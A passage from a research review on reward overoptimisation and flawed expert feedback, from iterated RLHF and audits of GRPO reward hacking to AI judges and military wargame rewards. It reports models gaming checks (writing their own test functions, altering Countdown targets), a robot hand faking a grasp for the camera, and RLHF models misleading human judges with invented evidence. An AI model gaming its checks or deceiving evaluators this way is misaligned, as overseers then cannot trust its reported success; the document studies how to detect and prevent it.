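Reward models of every size improved with more labels once they had about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they predicted the expert's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a difference that training four times on the same comparisons did not. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

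Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since built the number of comparisons into the law. They used a simulated expert with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law fits the results closely ($R^2$ of 97 to 99 percent) and still holds when the labels are noisy. Such a law could help a project decide how far to optimise before consulting the expert again.

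### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of labelling and retraining. In each round, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and instead of a human labeller, a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and a language model with 410 million parameters then trained on its scores. Most versions of the experiment used eight random seeds.

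In the first round, the true score collapsed and fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, models that had restarted from the original stayed above zero even that far out. The results depended on how the researchers used what earlier rounds had produced:

| What to reuse | Best option | What happened with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Old comparisons | Pool all of them | Using only the newest 1,000, or a mixed sample of the same size, still prevented the collapse but gave lower scores at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
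| Old reward models | None | Averaging the models' scores or their weights did about as well as using the newest model alone |
| The last trained policy | None: restart from the original | Continuing from the last policy left the average true score at or below zero in rounds three and four |

Pooling gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so some of its advantage must come from more data. But the versions that used only the newest 1,000 also did much better than the first round, which suggests that judging the model's current answers also helps. A reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's answers would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include one.

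Combining reward models worked better when the models were larger. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) studied ensembles in a single round of training. Averaging the scores brought limited gains, and more cautious combinations looked more promising. Wolf and colleagues found that, with reward models of 160 million parameters, taking either the average or the lowest score from all the models so far came close to pooling the comparisons by round four. This could help a project that has kept its old reward models but not the comparisons.

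The last row of the table matters most for anyone relying on an expert to correct a model. Long training makes a model's answers less varied, and a model that had learned to exploit its reward often couldn't recover, even with a better reward model. Starting each round partway between the last policy and its starting point allowed steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. So if the expert finds serious exploitation, retraining an earlier version is probably safer than continuing from the current one.

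Gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version. In every round, the learned and true rewards diverged again as training moved the model far from its starting point. Further rounds may not remove the remaining overoptimisation. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. Wolf and colleagues note that this generally isn't true of reinforcement learning.

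### Why a rare pass has so much influence

A project can also leave the surrogate unchanged and use the judgements to correct individual rewards during training. This has become relevant in practice because many language models now train on tasks with automatic checks. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two tasks in which models learn to cheat such a check. In LeetCode, a collection of programming problems, the model can write its own test function, which the grader then runs. In Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can change the target to match the result of its formula. A stronger check exposes both tricks. Li and colleagues limited how much they could use the stronger check and studied how best to use it within that limit.

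Their models learned by group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. Training depends on the answer's advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

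In LeetCode, the model writes 16 answers per problem. An answer that passes the surrogate check earns $a = 3.5$, and a well-formed answer that fails earns $b = 0.5$. If a single hack passes and the other 15 answers fail, the average reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the hack's advantage is 3.75. If eight answers pass, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.55, so each passing answer has an advantage of only about 0.97. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero.

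An uncaught hack therefore has the most influence when few other answers in its group pass. Checking a lone pass takes one label and can correct an advantage of 3.75, while checking a group with eight passes takes eight labels, each of which corrects an advantage of 0.97. Li and colleagues check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they have checked a set fraction of all passes. For example, if three groups have 1, 3 and 8 passes and the fraction is a third, they check the four passes in the first two groups.

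They prove that, under certain conditions, this order leaves the lowest total advantage on hacks among rules that choose whole groups by their number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward. The main condition is that a label must not become more valuable as the number of passes grows. The order was optimal in 123 of 144 comparisons based on real model answers and very close to optimal in the rest.

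### What reward to give a caught hack

Li and colleagues give a caught hack a lower reward than an honest failure. If a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, a caught hack earns $2b - a$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. In LeetCode this is $2 \times 0.5 - 3.5 = -2.5$. The table shows the effect on a group with four hacks and twelve honest failures.

| Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
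|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (the penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

If a caught hack counts as an ordinary failure, all 16 rewards in the group are equal and the model learns nothing from them. It still learns to hack from groups that nobody checked. The penalty for a caught hack teaches the model to hack less.

The penalty made a large difference in training. When Li and colleagues checked the eight LeetCode groups with the fewest passes at each step and treated hacks as failures, 46 percent of answers in the last ten steps were hacks. Checking eight random groups gave a similar rate, 42 percent. With the penalty, checking the groups with the fewest passes reduced hacking to 0.04 percent.

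Treating hacks as failures did not reliably stop them, even when the researchers checked every passing answer. Across three seeds, between 1 and 21 percent of answers late in training were still hacks, whereas the penalty eliminated them. This is partly because a model can solve a problem correctly and still write its own test function. Such an answer passes the stronger check, so training reinforces the habit. An expert who judges only whether the final program works would also mistakenly approve such answers.

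### Results in the two coding tasks

The LeetCode experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 40 steps, starting from a version that already cheated in 24 percent of its answers. The budget covered a third of the passes, and hacks that were caught received the penalty. The table shows results for three seeds, except for the unchecked run, which had only one.

| Which passes to check | Hacks in the last ten steps | Average number of labels |
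|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% | 2,575 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,353 |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first needed about half as many labels, because the budget was a share of the passes and there were fewer passes once hacking stopped. On new problems, 0.1 to 0.3 percent of answers from models trained this way were hacks, compared with 49 to 62 percent for models trained with random group checks. Both sets of models solved about the same share of the new problems, so someone tracking only correct solutions would have missed the hacking.

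A smaller budget can fail to stop hacking. When Li and colleagues checked a tenth of the passes, hacking stayed above 40 percent in both seeds, but when they checked a fifth, it almost disappeared. At the smaller budget, a much heavier penalty of −11.5 reduced hacking for a while, but hacking eventually returned, reaching 45 percent.

The total advantage of the hacks at the start was a useful warning sign of such failures. Li and colleagues calculated it for each audit plan on about 1,000 problems before training, and predicted that hacking would die out if the total was negative and persist if it was positive. These predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 registered in advance. The size of the total was less informative. In one test, a more complicated plan did worse despite its lower total.

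Results were similar on Countdown-Code with a 3-billion-parameter model and the stronger check limited to 28 percent of passes. In one seed, checking the groups with the fewest passes first resulted in hacks in 0.08 percent of late answers, compared with 50 percent when checking random groups. Accuracy on new problems was also 5.3 percentage points higher. In all three seeds, checking the groups with the fewest passes first kept accuracy on new problems within about two points of that achieved by checking every pass.

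These experiments are short, use small models on two tasks, and all begin after the model has learned to cheat. Li and colleagues haven't tested whether hacking returns in longer training. In both tasks the stronger check was a reliable program that takes little compute, so the limit on its use was artificial.

### Choosing groups to get an accurate estimate

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) used a different criterion in the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib's team favoured groups with more passes because this made their estimate of the full check's result less noisy. They worked with a fixed set of answers from coding agents and didn't train a model. They aimed to estimate the training signal accurately, which doesn't require finding the hacks with the most influence.

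Their method corrects for the groups it skips. If a group has a one in three chance of being checked, the method triples the change that a check makes to the group's advantages. For example, a check with the penalty would change the lone hack's advantage from 3.75 to −3.75, a change of −7.5. With tripling, a checked hack gets $3.75 - 3 \times 7.5 = -18.75$, and an unchecked one keeps 3.75. The average over many groups is −3.75, the same as if every group had been checked, but each update is either far too large or in the wrong direction.

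Li and colleagues trained models with this correction, with every group equally likely to be checked. The table shows results from one Countdown-Code seed. It gives hacks and correct answers as shares of all answers in the last ten training steps.

| Method | Hacks | Correct answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 0.08% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Correction, equal chances | 2.19% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
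| Correction, higher chances for groups with few passes | 0.27% | 44.7% | 1,498 |
| Check every pass | 0.12% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

Giving every group an equal chance of being checked, with the correction, controlled hacking fairly well but lowered accuracy. Across three seeds, the resulting models scored 8.0 to 11.5 points lower on new problems than models trained by checking the groups with the fewest passes first. Giving groups with few passes a higher chance of being checked recovered most of this loss in the one seed tested, but the researchers used another 5,250 labels to set those chances, which the table leaves out.

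The correction did better when labels were very scarce. With a tenth of the passes in LeetCode checked, it reduced hacking to 0.8 percent in one seed, while checking groups with the fewest passes first had failed. Magnifying each correction lets a few checks outweigh many unchecked hacks. Li and colleagues got the same benefit by multiplying their corrections by 3.1. These results don't test Sakib and colleagues' preference for groups with more passes, since the trained versions either used equal chances or favoured groups with fewer passes.

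### Buying answers to the right problems

Sometimes there is no automatic check, and the surrogate is the model's agreement with itself. The system treats the most common answer in each group of answers as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that this improves a model's mathematics at first, then often ruins it. A wrong majority answer earns a reward and becomes more common, which makes later majorities wrong more often.

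Their remedy is to buy the true answer to 20 percent of the problems. To decide which, they define the corrective advantage gap, which measures how much the true answer would change what the model learns:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

$A$ lists the advantages a group's answers would get if they were scored against the true answer, and $\tilde A$ lists those they get when scored against the majority answer. Suppose five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15. If 12 is correct, the gap between $A$ and $\tilde A$ is zero, and a label would change nothing. If 15 is correct, every advantage changes sign. If neither is correct, all the true advantages are zero, so the gap is half as large as when 15 is correct.

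Calculating the gap requires knowing the true answer, so the method, CARE, has to predict it. One small classifier estimates whether the majority is right, using signals such as the distribution and length of the answers. CARE trains on the majority answer for the problems where that answer looks most reliable. A second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE requests labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest from training.

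The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for models of three sizes.

| Source of the labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for the 20% with the most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest actual gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
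| CARE, 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling problems chosen at random barely helped, because the model still learned its own mistakes from the other 80 percent. CARE even beat the selection that used the actual gap, but only because it also discarded unreliable majority answers. The other methods improved too when Wang and colleagues trained them on just the problems with true answers, and CARE then beat most of them. With the smallest model, CARE with 40 percent of the true answers matched training on all of them.

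Li and colleagues tried choosing groups by the actual gap in Countdown-Code. In one seed, this controlled hacking and preserved accuracy as well as their own rule did, with 648 labels instead of 1,403, mainly because it skipped groups where a check would change nothing. The selection relied on knowing the true labels in advance, but the result shows how many labels a good predictor could save.

### With a slower expert who makes mistakes

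In the LeetCode experiments, checking the groups with the fewest passes first required about 34 labels per training step. If an expert needed five minutes per label, training would pause for almost three hours at every step, and all 1,353 labels would take 113 hours, compared with about two hours for the training itself. The four rounds of comparisons in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues would suit a person better. At one minute per comparison, each round would take about 17 hours of work, which several people could share, and training could run without interruption between rounds.

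Delay also makes it less useful to check the groups with the fewest passes first. That order helps when many of the hacks are in groups with few passes, which stops being true as cheating spreads. In LeetCode runs that treated hacks as failures, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80 percent. The groups with the fewest passes then held no more hacks than randomly chosen groups. Once all 16 answers in a group are hacks, catching them all has no effect, because the rewards are still equal. An expert who can answer only once a week should probably start before cheating is common.

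CARE's way of getting labels may suit some experts better, since one correct answer determines the reward for every answer in the group. But the expert has to solve the problem, which must have a single correct solution. A convoy has no single right plan, so a commander would have to judge each plan separately.

Occasional random mistakes would weaken the training signal without reversing it, so the model would still learn, but more slowly. If the expert misjudges one pass in ten, a lone hack has an average advantage of $0.9 \times (-3.75) + 0.1 \times 3.75 = -3.0$, and a lone correct answer has $+3.0$. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. An expert who distrusted unusual solutions, for example, would teach the model to avoid them even when they were correct. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, around 40 percent of the passes that Li and colleagues checked were genuine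 solutions, often to problems that most of the model's answers had failed.

Li and colleagues also warn that if the check consistently misses one kind of hack, training will push the model towards that kind. Suppose that in the group with four hacks and twelve failures, the expert catches three of the hacks but always misses the fourth kind. The three caught hacks lower the group's average reward, so the advantage of the missed one rises from 1.68 to 2.25. The model then learns the missed hack faster from that group than it would with no expert.

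## What if the expert's judgement is wrong?

An expert's answer can be wrong because the expert can't see what really happened, makes a mistake, or misunderstands what the system can do. A system that trains on the answers may also learn to produce outcomes that look better than they are. Collecting more answers helps only with random mistakes.

### Judging by appearances

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People judged what they saw through a single camera, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

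From that angle, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so even careful judges were fooled. Adding more judges wouldn't have helped, because they would have seen the same picture. An untrained hand would rarely end up in this position, but training favours whatever earns approval, and hovering in front of an object is easier than picking it up.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. In general, the expert needs evidence that differs between a real success and a fake one. For the hand, a second camera or a requirement to lift the object could also provide it. For a convoy, the expert could check a count of the cargo at the destination instead of a map that shows the vehicles have arrived.

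Better evidence usually raises the query cost, so a project may be able to gather it only for a random sample. Suppose an expert approves 200 runs from video, and a close inspection of a random 20 finds that 6 only appeared to succeed. Then about 60 of the 200 approvals are probably wrong, give or take 20. The project should stop training on the video judgements until it has fixed the camera view.

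### Random mistakes and shared bias

Suppose clinicians rate two treatment plans on a scale from 1 to 10. The plan without surgery deserves a 7 and the plan with surgery a 6. Each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how often the better plan gets the higher average rating, first if the clinicians have no bias and then if they all overrate surgery by 1.5 points.

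| Ratings of each plan | Better plan wins, no bias | Better plan wins, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
| 4 | 76% | 36% |
| 16 | 92% | 24% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 4% |

Without bias, more ratings make the right choice almost certain. With the shared bias, they do the same for the wrong choice, because the average rating for surgery settles at 7.5 instead of 6. The typical error in the average of $n$ ratings is

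$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $b$ is the shared bias and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random error. For the surgery plan, this is 2.5 points with one rating and 1.51 with 100, and it never falls below 1.5.

A bias that raised both plans' ratings equally would not change which one was rated higher. Asking one clinician repeatedly averages out occasional mistakes but not personal leanings, which requires asking different clinicians. Even then, a belief they all picked up in the same training would remain. To find a shared bias, a project needs experts from different backgrounds or later evidence of how the patients did.

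Experts can disagree a great deal. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a language model. When two researchers judged the same pair of proposals separately, they preferred the same one only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgement after discussion, researchers outside that discussion agreed with it 68 percent of the time.

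Discussion alone didn't produce this gain. Baig and colleagues report that agreement across all confidence levels was 49 percent after discussion, slightly lower than before. Among strongly confident judgements made without discussion, it was 59 percent. Keeping only strongly confident judgements made after discussion left 65 of 353 comparisons, so a project that copied this method would have to discard most of its experts' answers. Requiring a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale raised agreement to 83 percent, but left fewer than 20 comparisons between proposals written for the same question.

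The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such errors. In another 23 percent they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 percent they weighted importance, novelty and ease differently.

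Experts who weight outcomes differently have different true objectives. The people responsible for the system have to decide between those objectives, not average the weights as if the difference were an error. Experts who agree can still all be wrong, as they would be if every clinician overrated surgery.

### Wrong beliefs about what the system can do

An expert can want the right outcome but ask for the wrong thing. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing afterwards. A supervisor who has confused the switches will write a reward that leads the agent to the unsafe state.

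The supervisor thinks the safe switch is the dangerous one, so they would reject any reward function that makes the agent press it. Methods that search for a single true reward, such as inverse reward design, therefore can't solve the problem.

The supervisor's confusion matters in this example only because the reward is attached to the switches. It wouldn't matter if the agent could collect a reward for being in the safe state. This is an argument for asking experts about outcomes. A supervisor who is confused about the switches may name the wrong one when correcting the agent's action, but can still reject the result after seeing the agent reach the unsafe state.

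Mechergui and Sreedharan replace the true reward with a set of expectations about which states the agent visits. An expectation can require, for example,

$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^{\pi}(s) = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_{s \in S_e} x^{\pi}(s) > 0$$

where $x^{\pi}(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $S_e$ is a set of states. The first kind of expectation means "never go there" and the second means "go there at some point". A reward is misspecified if it meets all the expectations in the environment as the person imagines it, but at least one of its best policies breaks an expectation in the real environment.

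People seldom list all their expectations. There may be too many states, and nobody thinks to forbid something they believe is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm therefore works backwards from the written reward, using one model of the environment as the person imagines it and another of the environment as it is:

1. In the imagined environment, list the states that no best policy visits. Any of these might be forbidden. A state that some best policy visits can't be forbidden, or the person would have rejected the reward.
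2. List the states that every best policy visits. Any of these might be a goal.
3. In the real environment, look for a policy that avoids the whole first list and visits the whole second list. If there is one, use it without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, find the policy that comes closest and ask the person about the states where it departs from the lists. Update the lists with the answers and try again.

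Suppose a planner writes a reward for a convoy, believing that a bridge is open. Every route the planner thinks is best crosses the bridge, and none passes through a certain village. But the bridge is closed, and the only way to the destination is through the village. The system asks whether the convoy must cross the bridge and whether it must avoid the village. If both answers are no, the system can send the convoy through the village. If either is yes, no acceptable plan exists.

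Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of gridworld in which the imagined map differed from the real one. They compared it with a modified version of inverse reward design, which can't make queries. The table shows averages for the largest grids.

| Task | Cells in the grid | Questions asked by the algorithm | Expectations broken by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
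| Walkway the person doesn't know about | 121 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Misplaced obstacles | 121 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms with doors | 144 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Misplaced puddles | 121 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze with unknown paths | 81 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The algorithm took less than five minutes on every grid, while an older method that also asks questions didn't solve any problems within its 30-minute limit. The algorithm's design guarantees that any policy it settles on breaks no expectations.

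The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative because the modified version skipped the original method's inference. Instead, it rewarded every possible goal and penalised every possibly forbidden state. Its failures show that guessing from the two lists isn't enough, but they don't show how well the original method would have done.

The guarantee also needs truthful answers. In these tests, a program looked them up, and the algorithm had an exact model of the person's beliefs. Finding out what a commander believes about a planning system would take separate questions. A practical first step is to tell experts how the system's environment differs from the one they know, and to show them the result of any correction before training on it.

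### Misreading which options the expert had

The system can also misunderstand the expert. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

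The choice set is the set of options the person was choosing among. Reward-learning methods commonly assume that a person with choice set $C$ picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

where $R$ is the person's reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

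Suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to care about packaging or peanuts, and that the preferred pack is worth 2 points and the other 0. If the shopper saw both packs, the purchase raises the probability that they care about packaging from 50 to 88 percent. If they saw only one, they would have bought it either way, so the probability should stay at 50 percent.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from such mistakes in four gridworlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own choice set, and a robot inferred the reward using a different set. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost on average by not using the correct set. A negative number means the mistake helped.

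| Was the best route open to the person? | Routes the robot assumed were open | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

When the person could choose the best route, the mistakes did almost no harm on average. The first two rows cancel exactly because the person picks the same best route from either set, so swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. A particular mistake can still do harm, and a real robot may make one kind of mistake more often than the other.

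The average loss is much higher in the last row because the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. Suppose a person can demonstrate only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot leaves out the other bad route and wrongly assumes that several short, safe routes were available, it will infer that the person wants to walk a long way through lava. Losses varied widely around the average. Even in this row the typical loss was zero, but the largest was almost 25.

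Freedman and colleagues suggest that when a system is unsure which options the expert had, it should assume too many rather than too few, which makes the worst case less likely. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the system chooses the two trajectories itself, but an expert who missed part of one clip is in the same position as the shopper. Letting experts answer "I cannot compare these" helps if they know they missed something. Corrections need more care. An expert who changes a convoy's route by moving a line on a screen can choose only routes the screen allows, and the system should take those limits into account.

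### Learning to please the judge

In the clinic example, the ratings had the same errors whatever the system did. Training can change these errors by moving the system towards outcomes that the judge overrates. The robot hand is a simple case, and language models can similarly learn to produce arguments that the judge overrates.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared the verdicts with an answer key. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing programs. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

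If half of a model's answers are wrong, a rise of 24 points in the acceptance of wrong answers adds 12 points to its overall approval. A developer who tracked only approval would think the model was improving. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed people's simple tests.

These judges had little time and weren't specialists in every question, so an expert might do better. But experts, especially commanders, also judge under time limits, and a stronger model can make mistakes that are harder to find. If the system writes the explanations attached to queries, they could make this worse, because training can make the explanations more persuasive too.

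The best safeguard is to measure approval and correctness separately. The project can occasionally have someone check a random sample of outcomes far more slowly than usual, perhaps with a second expert or by waiting for later results. It can then track the share of bad outcomes that the usual judge approved. If that share rises during training, the system is learning to please the judge. The results of these checks should not be used in training, or the system may learn to satisfy the slower check as well.

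### Can an AI model stand in for the expert?

An AI judge could look at every outcome at little cost, so the query budget would no longer be a limit. But a system could learn to please this judge too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model, seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression and was not measured.

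*TASTE* measures how well AI judges agree with human experts. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They then asked models which proposal the researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60 percent of pairs, and every other model scored close to chance.

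Baig and colleagues put human performance at 77 percent. For each proposal, they randomly chose the score of one of two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the researcher who set the label. They then checked whether the scores for each pair of proposals gave the same preference as the label. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

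The gap between 60 and 77 percent is uncertain, because each model's result could be off by about ten points. The models also made systematic mistakes. Changing the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to focus on this.

That second bias seems to explain much of Fable 5's shortfall. The model scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60 percent, so it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A developer needs human judgements to find a bias like this, and can then fix it.

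On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had made a proper effort. The reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the schedule in the paper confirms this. The models wrote little and couldn't search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting and 60 percent at its highest. Another reader suggested letting several models debate, since the researchers had been able to discuss their scores.

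A generally capable model may still disagree with experts on this kind of question. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance at matching the experts' labels. Those labels record what a few researchers preferred, not which projects would have succeeded, so a model that disagreed with them could sometimes have been right.

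Models do much better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well they design experiments and draw conclusions on eight AI research problems with measurable scores. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, at about one-thirtieth of the cost. But this means an AI judge is most reliable where a trustworthy score already exists, which is also where the expert is least needed.

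Asking a weak judge many times won't necessarily help. If a judge is right 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 answers will be right about 85 percent of the time. But repeated answers from one model share its biases, so the real improvement would probably be much smaller.

A project that wants to use an AI judge should first test it on outcomes that its own experts have already judged. If it does well, it could screen outcomes and pass the doubtful ones to the expert, along with a few random ones in case it misses something. Its verdicts could also serve as a control variate, which makes an estimate from a few expert judgements more precise without adding bias. If verdicts are yes or no and both answers are equally common, 60 percent agreement with the expert means a correlation of only 0.2. Ten expert judgements would then give about the same precision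 as 10.4 used alone. At 77 percent agreement, they would give about the same precision as 14.

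## What would this look like with a military commander?

Armed forces already use simulated battles to compare plans, so a commander could judge how a planning system's plans turn out in simulation before anyone acts on them. A fixed reward is likely to fail in military command because objectives change during an operation, commanders have to weigh gains against lives and the risk of escalation, and some consequences appear only after the fighting is over.

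### Changing objectives and misleading scores

In *AI and Wargaming* (2020), Goodman, Risi and Lucas examined these problems for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In one example, a player trying to take a strategic location is ordered to fall back and reinforce another front. Suppose the location is a hill, and the reward is 10 points for taking it, minus 2 for each vehicle lost. An attack that takes the hill and loses three vehicles earns 4 points. After the order, the hill is worth nothing and the same attack is worth −6, but a system with the old reward will still attack.

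Goodman and colleagues expected it to remain difficult for some time to get a system to pursue an objective it had not trained on. None of the games they compared with wargames, including chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2, changed objectives in this way.

One response is to train agents on changing orders. The agents in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) learn to follow commands to attack, defend or split the force, among others. A program checks whether they meet a written criterion for each command by a deadline. But a success covers only one period of checking, so an agent can pass and then stop complying. The designers also have to write a criterion for every command, and each criterion is a new surrogate that could be wrong.

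Wargames often convert casualties, territory and cost into victory points. Goodman and colleagues warn that weighting these badly can produce implausible behaviour. Human players sometimes gamble everything on the last turn because the game ends before the enemy can respond, and AI agents are especially prone to this. A search could instead look for several policies that are good in different ways. One might keep casualties and fuel use low, while another destroys more of the enemy's forces. A commander could then choose between them without having to decide how many points to assign to casualties or fuel.

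The running score can also mislead, because a force may have to accept early losses to win an important position later. The commander therefore needs to see the whole operation, and even that may be too short to show the consequences. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that systems could learn to pursue tactical success without regard for escalation. If a simulation ends with the battle, the commander has to guess what the enemy's government would do next.

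### The points that trained an artificial commander

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory trained "artificial commanders" to lead a brigade's attack across a wadi, a riverbed with few crossing points. They used a modified version of StarCraft II and a military simulator called OpSim, each with a hand-written reward.

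| Event | StarCraft II | OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed | +10 | +1 |
| Friendly unit destroyed | −10 | −1 |
| Enemy unit damaged | none | +0.5 |
| Friendly unit damaged | none | −0.5 |
| Movement | +10 for crossing the wadi, −10 for retreating | −0.01 per step for each kilometre from the goal |

These reward values reflect strong judgments about how to fight a war. In StarCraft II, a unit that crosses the wadi and destroys one enemy unit before being destroyed gains 10 points overall, while a unit that stays safely on its own side gains none. In OpSim, spending ten steps 10 kilometres from the goal brings the same penalty as losing a unit. Neither reward counts ammunition or fuel, although OpSim can use both when it ranks plans.

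The agents did well by their own measures. After 8,000 simulated battles, the StarCraft II agent scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units. The OpSim agent trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours. Compared with a set of rules written by military experts, it reduced average friendly losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised enemy losses from 5.4 to 8.4.

In early experiments, an agent exploited a simulator fault that let armoured vehicles cross terrain that should have been impassable. Goecks and colleagues note that people often discover such tricks only by inspecting the agent's behaviour after training. They also acknowledge that their agents will sacrifice units for a higher final reward, which a human commander might not accept. A larger penalty for losses could discourage this, but they found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals.

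Army researchers still write rewards this way. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning tool for small US Army units. In its first task, a squad of about ten soldiers has to destroy an enemy squad. The agent earns 5 points for eliminating the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed. It loses 5 points if its own squad is eliminated and 0.5 for each of its own soldiers killed. It also earns 0.002 for each decision that brings it closer to the enemy and loses 0.0008 for each one that takes it farther away.

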